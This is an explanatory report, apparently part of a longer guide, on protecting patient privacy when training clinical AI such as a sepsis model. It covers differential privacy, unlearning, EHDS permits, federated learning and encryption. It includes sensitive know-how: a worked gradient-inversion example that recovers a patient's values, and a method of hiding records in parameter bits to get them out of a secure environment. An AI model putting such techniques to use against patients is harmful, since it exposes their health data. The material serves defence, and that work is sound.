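Attack tests can only show that known attacks fail, whereas differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against all attacks, including ones not yet invented. It requires that training be nearly as likely to produce a given model without any one patient's data as with it.

Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without one patient. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of models it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S, and also with D and D′ swapped:

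Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits how much one patient's data can change the odds of any given result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure and should be far below one divided by the number of patients, which is 0.0000025 for 400,000 patients. If δ were that value, a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's chart would satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

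Engineers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns:

1. For each small batch of patients, the software calculates how each patient's data would change the parameters.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that an unusual patient can't have a large effect.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise and updates the model.
4. It keeps a running total of the privacy lost over all the updates, which gives the final ε.

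The definition limits membership inference directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Mrs Keller was in the training data. If she was, the chance that he says so is his true positive rate, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. If she was not, it is his false positive rate, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Therefore:

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ

If the attacker accepts 1% false positives and δ is negligible, the bound gives:

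| ε | e^ε | Most true positives possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.09 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit, since the formula gives 2,981% |

At ε = 1, the attacker does little better than chance. The bound reaches 100% at about ε = 4.6 and is no longer useful above that. But even at ε = 8, an attacker who accepts only 0.01% false positives can detect at most about 30% of the patients in the data.

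A published ε also means little unless the developer states what counts as one record. If D and D′ differ by one hospital admission, ε = 1 applies to a single admission. A patient with 20 admissions is guaranteed only ε = 20, which is almost no protection. The sepsis group should calculate ε for datasets that differ by all of one patient's admissions.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise makes a model less accurate, and how much depends on the task. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays. Average AUC, a measure of how well the model separates patients with a finding from those without it, fell from 89.7% to 87.4% with private training at ε = 7.89. Private training largely did not worsen discrimination by age or sex, but performance seemed to fall more for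 difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

Differential privacy has worked less well on intensive-care records. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar et al., 2021) reports steep losses in accuracy when it was applied to prediction from such records, and found that large demographic groups could influence the predictions disproportionately. This happens because the method limits each patient's effect on the model, which matters little for a pattern that 50,000 patients share but can erase one that only 30 share. The people most exposed to memorisation may therefore get the least accurate predictions from a private model. The sepsis group should measure accuracy separately for small patient groups before choosing ε.

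Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy with an ε of 8 or more is worth having. At that level, the mathematical guarantee gives almost no protection against an attacker who tolerates some errors. But the guarantee assumes the worst case, an attacker who knows everything except whether one patient took part. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller and colleagues (2024) found that even very large values of ε stopped attacks that reconstruct images, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

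That seems a sensible minimum for publishing weights. A large ε alone would not prove that the model is anonymous, so the group would still need attack tests. If the group can reach ε = 1 without the model missing more cases of sepsis, it will have much stronger evidence of anonymity.

### Erasing one patient from a model

A European patient may ask the group to erase her data. Deleting her records from the dataset is simple, but removing her data from the trained model is harder. The right to erasure does not apply to the model if it is anonymous, but if it still contains her data, the group must remove that data unless an exception applies. HIPAA gives patients no right to erasure, so in the United States the issue arises mainly when a contract ends or a regulator intervenes.

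Retraining without her record is the most reliable method. It is also practical for the sepsis model, because the run in the earlier log example took 4 hours and 36 minutes. The group could collect requests and retrain every few months, which it may want to do anyway as treatment changes. Retraining a large language model is much less practical. Bortnikov and Gosten give the example of a Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 15 trillion word fragments.

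Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence with less computation than full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the data, training a separate small model on each part, and combining the models' predictions. If the group divides its 320,000 training patients into 20 parts, erasing one patient means retraining on only 16,000. The benefit shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 20 requests would affect about 13 of the 20 parts on average. Each small model also learns from less data, which may reduce accuracy for rare conditions.

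Other methods adjust the finished model so that it performs worse on the patient's record. They are fast but don't guarantee that the record's influence is gone. The best test is to retrain a second model without the record and check that nobody can tell the two models apart, but a group that can do this could use the retrained model instead of unlearning. Running membership inference on the erased record takes less computation, but a weak attack will make any method look successful.

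Unlearned information can also come back. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested language models after unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but this rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory. The unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding undid much of it. A hospital should therefore test the exact version of the model it will deploy.

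About 76% of respondents to the BfDI's consultation favoured simpler measures around the model, such as filters that block personal data in its output, and only 4% thought unlearning was usable. Filters can protect patients when the hospital controls the only way to query the model, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can require an organisation to delete a model. Under the EDPB's opinion, a European authority would normally start by ordering deletion of the part of the dataset that was used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, it may order deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. It may consider the risk to patients, the seriousness of the violation, the volume of personal data, whether the order is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the violation. For a small clinical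 model, retraining on lawful data will often be the proportionate remedy. Deleting a model that nurses already rely on could also harm patients, so an authority might allow time to replace it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many companies that HIPAA does not cover, has issued such orders. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data a diet app had collected from children without parental consent. Developers of consumer health apps risk similar orders.

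Any such order is hard to carry out if nobody knows which models were trained on which data. The group therefore needs to link every checkpoint to its dataset version, as in the sample log entry, and record who received a copy or built another model from it. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that erases personal data must tell each recipient, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the company has sold the sepsis model to 30 hospitals and the weights contain patient data, it may have to contact all 30.

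## Secure processing environments under the European Health Data Space

A secure processing environment is a controlled computing system in which approved users analyse data that they cannot download. Users take away only their results, which avoids many of the copies that make patient records hard to protect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) requires such an environment for every project that gets data on individual patients through a new permit system, the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029.

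The GDPR still applies under the EHDS. *Understanding the European Health Data Space* (Raj, 2026) describes the two as complementary, with the GDPR setting general rules and the EHDS adding procedures and institutions for health data. The EHDS also still allows private agreements, so the sepsis group could give records to the company under a contract, subject to the GDPR and national law. The permit system is more useful to a developer that has no hospital partner or needs records from several countries.

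### From the catalogue to the permit

Suppose the sepsis company wants records from hospitals in Finland and Germany. It starts with a public catalogue that describes each dataset's source, scope and main characteristics. Each country's health data access body, the public authority that decides on applications, maintains a national catalogue, and the Commission links the national catalogues.

In *EHDS:n artiklan 70 mukaiset malliasiakirjat* (2026), Juuti, a specialist at the Finnish permit authority Findata, shows how the central application system works. The applicant puts datasets into a "shopping basket" and chooses between two forms, and the system translates the answers and attachments before submission.

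A health data request produces only anonymous statistics. If the company wants to know how many patients had a lactate test within an hour of admission, the access body calculates the answer and the company never sees a record. To train a model, the company must instead apply for a data permit. It must explain the purpose and expected benefit, list the data and the people who will use them, and describe its safeguards, software and computing needs. A single application can cover both countries, but each access body makes its own decision.

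The purpose must be on the list in Article 53, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) reproduces. Only public bodies, or those working for them, may use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone may apply for these purposes:

- teaching in health or care at vocational or higher level;
- scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, including product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms";
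- improving care and treatment by using other people's health data.

The sepsis model fits the second. Under the regulation's recitals, research includes privately funded work and training AI for health care, which seems broader than the EDPB's draft six-factor test. A product project that fails the EDPB's test might therefore still qualify for a permit, and access bodies will have to reconcile the recitals with that test.

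Article 54 prohibits certain uses of health data whatever the applicant's purpose. Users may not process the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to discriminate in jobs, insurance or credit, to advertise, to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons, or in ways that break national ethical rules. These bans apply to the data, so if a company sold an anonymous model trained on it to an insurer, and the insurer ran the model on its own customers' records, the customers' main protection would probably be the GDPR and insurance law.

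The access body must also check that the data are necessary, that the applicant has suitable expertise and that its safeguards are sufficient. The regulation sets time limits for each stage:

| Stage | Normal limit | With an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospital supplies the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body makes them available | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
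| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

A company that applied on 1 April 2029 might not start work until December 2029, or June 2030 with both extensions. Countries can also designate trusted data holders, which assess applications for their own data and recommend a decision. This "simplified" procedure allows two months for the assessment and two for the decision, in total a month longer than the normal limit.

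A permit lists the data, the purpose, the authorised people, the fees and any special conditions. It lasts as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more.

### Legal bases and the form of the data

The access body must provide anonymised data if this is enough for the purpose. If the sepsis company shows that anonymised data is not enough, it gets pseudonymised data, and the access body or a trusted third party keeps the table that links codes to patients.

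Each party needs grounds under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR. Recital 52 of the EHDS regulation sets them out:

| Party | Article 6 basis | Article 9 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplies the data | Legal obligation | Public health and research |
| Access body | Public task | Those for public interests, health care, public health or research, as applicable |
| Company | Its own, such as legitimate interest | The regulation supplies the safeguards that the exception requires |

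This gives the company the main thing it lacks under the GDPR alone, where legitimate interest provides no exception for health data. It also reduces the differences between countries because, under the same recital, member states can no longer require patients' consent for secondary use through the EHDS. They may still add stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps. Germany's limits on passing hospital records to third parties should therefore not block a permit, even if they still apply to a private contract.

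### Work inside the environment

Article 73 requires access bodies to provide data under a permit only through an environment with these six protections:

1. Only people named in the permit may enter.
2. State-of-the-art measures minimise the risk that anyone reads, copies, changes or removes data without authorisation.
3. Only a limited number of identifiable people may load data into the environment, or inspect, change or delete what it holds.
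4. Every user has a unique identity and can reach only the data that the permit covers.
5. The environment keeps identifiable logs of access and activity for as long as auditors need them to verify all processing. It keeps access logs for at least one year.
6. The operator monitors these measures and responds to threats.

Access bodies must also arrange regular audits, including by third parties, and keep personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the Commission has found adequate.

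Article 73 does not mention encryption, but the duty to encrypt follows from the second protection and from Article 32 of the GDPR. The Commission will add technical requirements. The environment also helps control who can use the encryption keys, which is the weak point of encryption. The access body can hold the keys, and the company's notebooks, caches and checkpoints stay on machines that the company does not control. Access logs are also easier to match to permissions, because each person in the log must be listed in the permit.

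One year is a short minimum for keeping access logs, because the improper access at Memorial went unnoticed for that long. Operators must also keep logs for as long as audits require, which should lead to longer retention, but each operator decides the period.

A secure processing environment also cannot stop an authorised engineer from looking up someone she recognises or photographing her screen, so the regulation relies on penalties. Anyone who tries to re-identify a patient or takes personal data out of the environment risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the company from the EHDS for up to five years.

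The company is the controller for its work in the environment, and the access body is its processor. Unusually for a processor, the access body also decides what the company may take out of the environment.

### Checking what leaves

Users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each request. A reviewer usually checks a table for small numbers first. If the table shows that two patients from one village had both sepsis and HIV, a neighbour may be able to name them.

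Some disclosures appear only when a reader compares two results. Suppose one table covers 412 patients on a ward, 38 of whom have HIV. A second table leaves out patients over 90 and covers 411, 37 of whom have HIV. Neither table contains a small number, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the only patient over 90 has HIV. The reviewer therefore needs a record of everything the project has already exported from the environment.

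A model is much harder to check than a table because nobody can read through a million parameters. The regulation has no specific rule on whether a model that might have memorised patient records may leave the secure processing environment. But Article 61 provides that the results or output of secondary use "shall contain only anonymous data", so a model that retains personal data has to stay inside.

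Article 73 requires access bodies to review "electronic health data" in a download request. A company would have a weak argument that this excludes model parameters because they are not health data, since Article 61 covers all output and the fine for removing personal data does not depend on the data's format.

It would also be wrong to keep every model inside the secure processing environment. The regulation expressly allows people to train algorithms for medical devices, and a sepsis model has to leave the environment before it can be used to alert nurses. The regulation is best read as allowing an anonymous model to leave if the company shows that it meets the standard for anonymity in the EDPB's opinion on AI models. A small classifier that passes strong attack tests has a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, but a language model trained on the full text of nurses' notes is much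 less likely to do so.

Attack tests are easier to run inside the environment, where the original records are available for comparison. However, they are designed to detect accidental memorisation and may miss deliberate theft. If a model has a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, an engineer could overwrite the last eight bits of each with hardly any effect on accuracy. That would hide a million bytes, enough for about 1,700 patients' records at 300 two-byte values per patient. An access body can defend against this by rounding the parameters, or by reviewing the training code and running it itself.

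The company should agree on the export tests before it starts training, ideally as a special condition of the permit. The access body must delete the health data in the environment within six months after the permit expires. It would presumably also have to delete any model that still contains personal data, in which case the company would lose the money it spent on that model.

Article 61 also requires users to publish their results or output, normally within 18 months of finishing the processing. It does not specify whether this includes a model's parameters. Publishing the method and accuracy would probably be enough, because requiring users to release the parameters would expose patients to more privacy attacks and discourage the product development that Article 53 permits.

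### The patient's right to opt out

Under Article 71, anyone can opt out of secondary use through the EHDS at any time, without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. The opt-out applies only to permits and requests that access bodies approve afterwards. If a woman opts out in May, a company with a permit approved in April may keep using her data, possibly for ten years. She can still use her GDPR rights, such as the right to object, but these have conditions that the opt-out does not.

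The opt-out also works only if someone can identify the patient's data in the dataset. A hospital that no longer needs to identify the patients in its records does not have to keep their names just to honour opt-outs.

Member states may pass laws that override the opt-out in limited cases. The applicant must be a public body or other organisation with public health tasks, or act for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research "for important reasons of public interest", and have no other timely and effective way to obtain the data. The sepsis company could not use this exception for its own product.

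England's separate opt-out system shows how quickly patients can react. In the summer of 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally, more than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the plan. If 5% of the sepsis project's 400,000 patients opted out at random, losing 20,000 records would do little harm to the model. The harm would be greater if people with HIV or a psychiatric history opted out more often than others.

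### What data holders must do

Under Article 60, a data holder such as a hospital must supply data when the access body asks, even if it would rather keep them. It must also describe its datasets for the catalogue and check the descriptions at least once a year. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a business's turnover, whichever is higher, and deliberate obstruction or delay can bring a further daily penalty. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff and low turnover are generally exempt.

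The definition of a data holder also covers companies that develop health products. If the sepsis company became the controller of logs from its live system, a competitor might be able to apply for access to them.

Access bodies may charge fees in proportion to their costs, and these fees may include the hospital's cost of preparing the data. They must give the applicant an estimate before they issue the permit. Countries can set lower fees for university researchers and very small businesses.

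### The timetable and the implementing acts

The European Health Data Space's rules on secondary use apply to most categories of health data, including hospital records and data from medical devices, from 26 March 2029. In March 2031, they extend to genetic and other molecular data, data from clinical trials and research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network, HealthData@EU, from 2035.

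The regulation leaves many details to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts with the help of a committee of member states. The Commission has adopted two on other parts of the system. One set up the board of national representatives that promotes consistent application of the regulation (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/771*, 2026). The other concerns the exchange of records for patients' care (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU*, 2026).

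The acts on secondary use have reached different stages:

- **Dataset descriptions:** The Commission consulted on a draft from 14 April to 12 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026).
- **HealthData@EU:** A consultation on the technical rules ran from 1 to 29 September 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).
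- **Application and permit forms:** In June, Juuti expected a consultation in the autumn and a vote in December 2026.
- **Secure processing environments:** The Commission must set the technical and security requirements by 26 March 2027.

TEHDAS2, a European project that prepares guidance for the EHDS, has published a specification for secure processing environments. It sets out minimum technical, functional and security capabilities, and separates what a single environment must offer from the more ambitious goal of computing across several. An access body may buy the environment as a service from another organisation. The specification is not binding, but TEHDAS2 intends it to inform the Commission's acts.

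TEHDAS2 has also drafted guidance on anonymisation and opt-outs, listed in *Public consultation opens on guidelines for effective secondary use of health data* (2025). Much practical work remains, and participants in a workshop reported by TEHDAS2 (2026) named secure environments and multi-country trials among their priorities.

### Experience in Finland and England

Findata has granted permits since 2020 under a Finnish law similar in design to the EHDS, and since 2022 its users have had to work in audited environments. Finnish researchers have complained of slow decisions, high costs and difficulty working with foreign partners, who cannot simply combine the data with their own. The EHDS may make work with foreign partners easier by giving countries a common procedure, but its time limits would still allow long waits for decisions.

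A lack of computing power can be as great an obstacle as the permit. If the team needs 200 training runs of 4 hours and 36 minutes each to choose a good model, the runs will take 920 hours, or about 38 days of continuous computing. In an environment a fifth as fast, they would take more than six months. The company has to describe its computing needs in the application, before it has seen the data, and should allow for failed experiments.

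OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patient records held by family doctors in England, limits access further than the EHDS requires. Researchers write their code using invented data, and the platform runs it on the real records. The researchers see only results that have passed a check, and the platform publishes a log of the code it has run. This offers strong protection for statistical studies, but a team investigating why its model missed a case of sepsis may need to read the patient's record, which the platform does not allow.

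Better security cannot resolve a dispute over whether researchers have permission to use health data for a particular purpose. In 2025, researchers from two London universities were training Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people. They were working in NHS England's secure environment and planned to keep the model there to reduce the risk of leaks. NHS England paused the project after doctors' organisations objected that they had not known about this use of data gathered for COVID-19 research.

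### Objections and replies

Privacy campaigners object that the EHDS uses people's records unless they opt out. The Commission's 2022 proposal had no opt-out, and Parliament and the Council added one. Rak notes in *Anonymisation, Pseudonymisation and Secure Processing Environments* that data holders must make a "vast amount" of data available. Supporters reply that asking for consent would leave out many of the sickest patients, and that access bodies must publish every permit and refusal with reasons. The reply is a good one, because few patients can find out as much about a private contract between a hospital and a company. But publication helps only those who look, and the opt-out gives patients a real choice only if they hear about it before access bodies issue the first permits.

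DIGITALEUROPE's *Safeguarding IP and trade secrets in the EHDS* (2025), a paper from the technology industry's trade association, warns that countries may apply the EHDS protections for trade secrets differently because the regulation provides for no implementing act on them. Article 52 requires an access body to refuse access if it cannot adequately address a serious risk to trade secrets, and the Commission must recommend model contract terms. These terms will not be binding, so the association is right that decisions could differ between countries.

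Another complaint concerns research outside Europe. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, argues that transferring European data into pooled global datasets "is now a legal liability". That is too broad, because the GDPR still permits transfers under certain conditions. The EHDS route is much more restrictive. A Texan company can apply for data only if the United States has joined HealthData@EU or the Commission has recognised that it gives Europeans comparable access to health data. Even then, the company would have to work inside the secure processing environment and leave the records there.

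## Training without exposing or pooling the records

A secure processing environment gathers records in one protected place. Other techniques leave the records in each hospital or hide them from whoever does the computing. None of these techniques removes the need for permission. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records is still making secondary use of them, and the training results it sends out may still be personal data.

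| Technique | What leaves the hospital | What others see | Main remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Model updates | Each hospital's updates | Records that an attacker rebuilds from an update |
| Secure aggregation | Masked updates | Only the combined update | The combined update and the finished model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted values | Nothing readable without the key | The decrypted result |
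| Multi-party computation | Random-looking shares | Nothing, unless the computing parties collude | The result |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted records | Nothing, if the hardware works | Hardware flaws and careless programs |
| Synthetic data | Invented records | All the invented records | Copies of real patients |

### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameters instead of records. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD (2025), describes the usual cycle in a joint report with the EDPS:

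1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. Each hospital returns its new parameters, or the changes to them.
4. The server combines them and sends the result back for another round.

The most common way to combine them is a weighted average:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k is the value of a parameter after training at hospital k, n_k is the number of patients there, and n is the total number of patients at all hospitals. Suppose hospital A has 30,000 patients and hospital B has 10,000, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. After local training, the parameter for lactate is 0.80 at A and 0.40 at B. The server calculates 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70 and does the same for every other parameter. An unweighted average would give 0.60 and count each of B's patients three times as much as each of A's.

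Exchanging parameters can take little time. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026) linked hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg to train software that outlines organs on children's scans before radiotherapy. Communication took less than 3% of the training time, even though firewalls meant the two sites had to pass the parameters through a cloud folder.

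Federated training can be slow because the server usually needs every hospital's update before it can start the next round. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a melanoma project whose experiments took several days because the images were large and the sites' computers differed. The data is also harder to check. If one hospital records lactate in different units, the mismatch may go unnoticed because no engineer can compare its table with another hospital's. When the model misses a case, nobody outside the hospital can open the patient's chart to find out why.

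### How an update can reveal a record

A very simple sepsis model could multiply each measurement by a parameter, add the results and a constant, and convert the total into a risk p between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not. For a single patient, the standard training rule changes each parameter in proportion to (p − y) times its measurement, and the constant in proportion to (p − y).

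Suppose a patient has a lactate level of 4.0 and a heart rate of 118, the model gave her a sepsis risk of 0.3, and she developed sepsis. Then p − y = −0.7, and the hospital's update contains the numbers −2.8, −82.6 and −0.7. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third to recover 4.0 and 118 exactly, and can tell from the third number's minus sign that she had sepsis.

Hospitals normally train on many patients before sending an update, which mixes the patients' values together. For complex models, an attacker has to invent a record, calculate the update it would cause, and adjust the record until that update matches the one the hospital sent. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (Amin, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports rebuilding images of lung tissue almost perfectly from unprotected updates.

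Such attacks, known as gradient inversion, often fail under realistic conditions. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that most modern image models resisted the attacks even when an update came from a single image. The most vulnerable modern classifier, in its standard form, leaked part of the image in that case, but attacks on updates from two images recovered almost pure noise. This is limited reassurance for hospitals, because medical projects often use small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the set-ups that the team did break. The team also assumed that the server follows the rules and has no prior knowledge of what the images look like.

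### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the combined update without seeing any hospital's contribution. In the example, A contributes 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 and B contributes 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The two hospitals first agree on a secret random number, say 5.13. A adds it and sends 5.73, while B subtracts it and sends −5.03. The server adds the two messages and gets 0.70, but it cannot work out either hospital's contribution from the message that hospital sent.

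With more hospitals, each pair agrees on its own random number. If a hospital drops out during a round, its numbers no longer cancel, so practical systems need extra messages to correct the total.

The method protects hospitals from the server, but if there are only two, it does not protect them from each other. B knows that it contributed 0.10, so it can subtract this from the total of 0.70 to get A's parameter. Adding a third hospital prevents this unless two of the three collude.

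Hospitals can also add random noise to their updates to provide differential privacy. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports that combining this noise with secure aggregation significantly improves the balance between privacy and accuracy. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the updates, so each of ten hospitals can add a tenth of the noise variance it would need if the server saw its update separately.

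### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server could receive A's 0.60 and B's 0.10 in encrypted form and return an encrypted 0.70, which only the hospitals can read. The hospitals in such a system may all share one key, and any one of them could then expose the others' updates by giving the key to the server's operator.

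Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, measured the trade-offs of these methods on data about 660,427 people in Sweden. They divided anonymised national registry data among four sites, one per county, and trained a small neural network to predict heart attacks and heart failure.

| Training method | AUC | Share of cases found | Running time |
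|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 16.6% | 7 seconds |
| Federated | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10 h 29 min |
| Federated, encrypted updates | 0.686 | 19.0% | 17 h 42 min |
| Federated, noise added | 0.657 | 7.9% | 17 h 25 min |

Encrypting the updates lengthened federated training by 69% and did not reduce accuracy. The small differences in AUC between the first three methods are within the normal variation between test sets. Adding noise lowered the AUC only slightly, but the model then found fewer than half as many of the people who became ill. Some sites ran on small rented machines, which explains part of the large gap in training time between pooled and federated training. The encrypted update took up 5.4 megabytes even though the network had only 66 parameters.

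A hospital can also use homomorphic encryption to query a model that someone else runs. The measured running times vary widely:

- **Lung tissue images:** Amin and colleagues needed 72 seconds to classify 1,092 encrypted samples. Accuracy fell from 96.12% to 90.02%. The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so they had to approximate one step of the model, which may explain some of the loss.
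- **DNA, one sequence:** Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, needed 6,683 seconds, almost two hours, for a single short sequence. The answer matched the unencrypted one.
- **DNA, a faster design:** *CipherGenome* (2026) reports 5.03 seconds for a longer sequence, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption.

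In the two-hour experiment, the hospital keeps the key, stays online and decrypts intermediate values to calculate some steps itself. The company that runs the model sees only encrypted numbers, the length of the sequence and the timing. But the hospital sees enough of the intermediate values to copy the model, so this arrangement does little for a company that wants to keep its parameters secret.

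Encrypting less data also saves time. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026), which is not specifically about medical data, reports that encrypted processing fell from 4,518 to 251 seconds when the software encrypted only the sensitive part of an image. A hospital using this method would have to be sure the unencrypted part of a scan could not identify the patient.

None of these experiments trained a model on encrypted records, which would take far more computation than a single prediction. For the sepsis project, the realistic uses are encrypted updates and queries. Both support the security duties in Article 32 of the GDPR and HIPAA's Security Rule. The computing company is still subject to HIPAA, because HHS treats a cloud provider that holds encrypted ePHI as a business associate even if it has no key.

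### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result jointly without seeing each other's data. A common method splits every number into random shares. For example, three hospitals might want to know their total number of sepsis deaths. Each splits its count into three shares, one for each of three independent servers. Everybody keeps only the last three digits of any sum.

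| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A: 120 deaths | 417 | 388 | 315 |
| Hospital B: 45 deaths | 902 | 076 | 067 |
| Hospital C: 80 deaths | 233 | 640 | 207 |
| Server's total | 552 | 104 | 589 |

The three totals add up to 1,245, and the last three digits give the correct answer, 245. The shares on any one server reveal nothing about any individual hospital, because each share on its own is a random number.

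Additions like these take little computation. Multiplications require the servers to exchange messages, and a neural network needs millions of multiplications, so training can become very slow over an ordinary internet connection. The protection also fails if all three servers pool their shares, so the hospitals should choose operators with no common owner and forbid collusion by contract. Even then, the result can reveal C's number of deaths, because A and B can together subtract their own from 245.

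### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption leaves records readable in memory while a program works on them. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure by using special processors that keep a program and its data in a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypt whatever the processor sends to the machine's memory. The cloud provider's administrators control the machine but cannot read the enclave. The program works on unencrypted data inside the enclave, so it runs much faster than it would with homomorphic encryption.

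The hospital needs to know that it is sending records to a genuine enclave and not to an imitation. It finds out through remote attestation:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program in the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has reviewed.
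4. If they match, the hospital sends the enclave the key to the encrypted records.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If the hospital approved a training script that prints patients' rows to a log outside the enclave, those rows will leak. The finished model can also memorise patients' records, as it could on any other machine.

The hardware has flaws too. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack let researchers read data out of Intel's enclaves. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that a cheap device attached to a server's memory could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and chip makers generally do not promise to stop such attacks. The hospital therefore still depends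 on the data centre's locks and staff, and its risk analysis should treat an enclave as an additional safeguard alongside access limits and logs.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic records describe patients who do not exist. A developer trains a generator on real records to produce new ones with similar patterns, such as how lactate and blood pressure change together. The hospital shares only the synthetic records.

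Synthetic patient records are not anonymous by default, because the model that generates them can memorise its training data, as image generators have done with real patients' scans. If only one patient in the training data had a rare disease, synthetic patients with that disease may share that patient's age, drugs and test results. Differential privacy reduces this copying but usually makes the model less accurate for rare cases.

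The group can check for copying by measuring how close the synthetic charts are to the charts used for training and to similar charts kept out of it. If they are much closer to the training charts, the generator has probably copied. Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA has a special rule for synthetic data, so the group would then have to apply the GDPR's general anonymity test and one of HIPAA's de-identification tests. For HIPAA, an expert who can compare the synthetic charts with the originals would give better protection than a checklist.

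Training a generator of synthetic patient charts is itself a use of the real records and needs its own permission. Synthetic charts are most useful for writing and testing software before engineers get access to real data. Developers still have to show that a model trained on them is accurate for real patients.

### What recent health projects found

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested federated training on intensive-care records from three American health systems. Their study is the closest match to the sepsis project. They pooled the data for the experiment to compare federated with pooled training. The models predicted 12 events, such as death or the need for a ventilator.

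*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* describes a platform that Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) installed at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. They measured accuracy separately, in a simulation with blood tests from 25 donation centres.

| Project | Sites | People | Federated accuracy | Legal arrangement |
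|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkhart and colleagues | 3 | 122,251 | AUC 0.011 to 0.024 below pooled training | Ethics approval for two sites, data use agreement for the third |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 25 | 35,315 | AUC 0.872, the same as pooled training | Existing clinical trial data |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 | 272 | Slightly better than local models; no pooled comparison | Informed consent and ethics approval |

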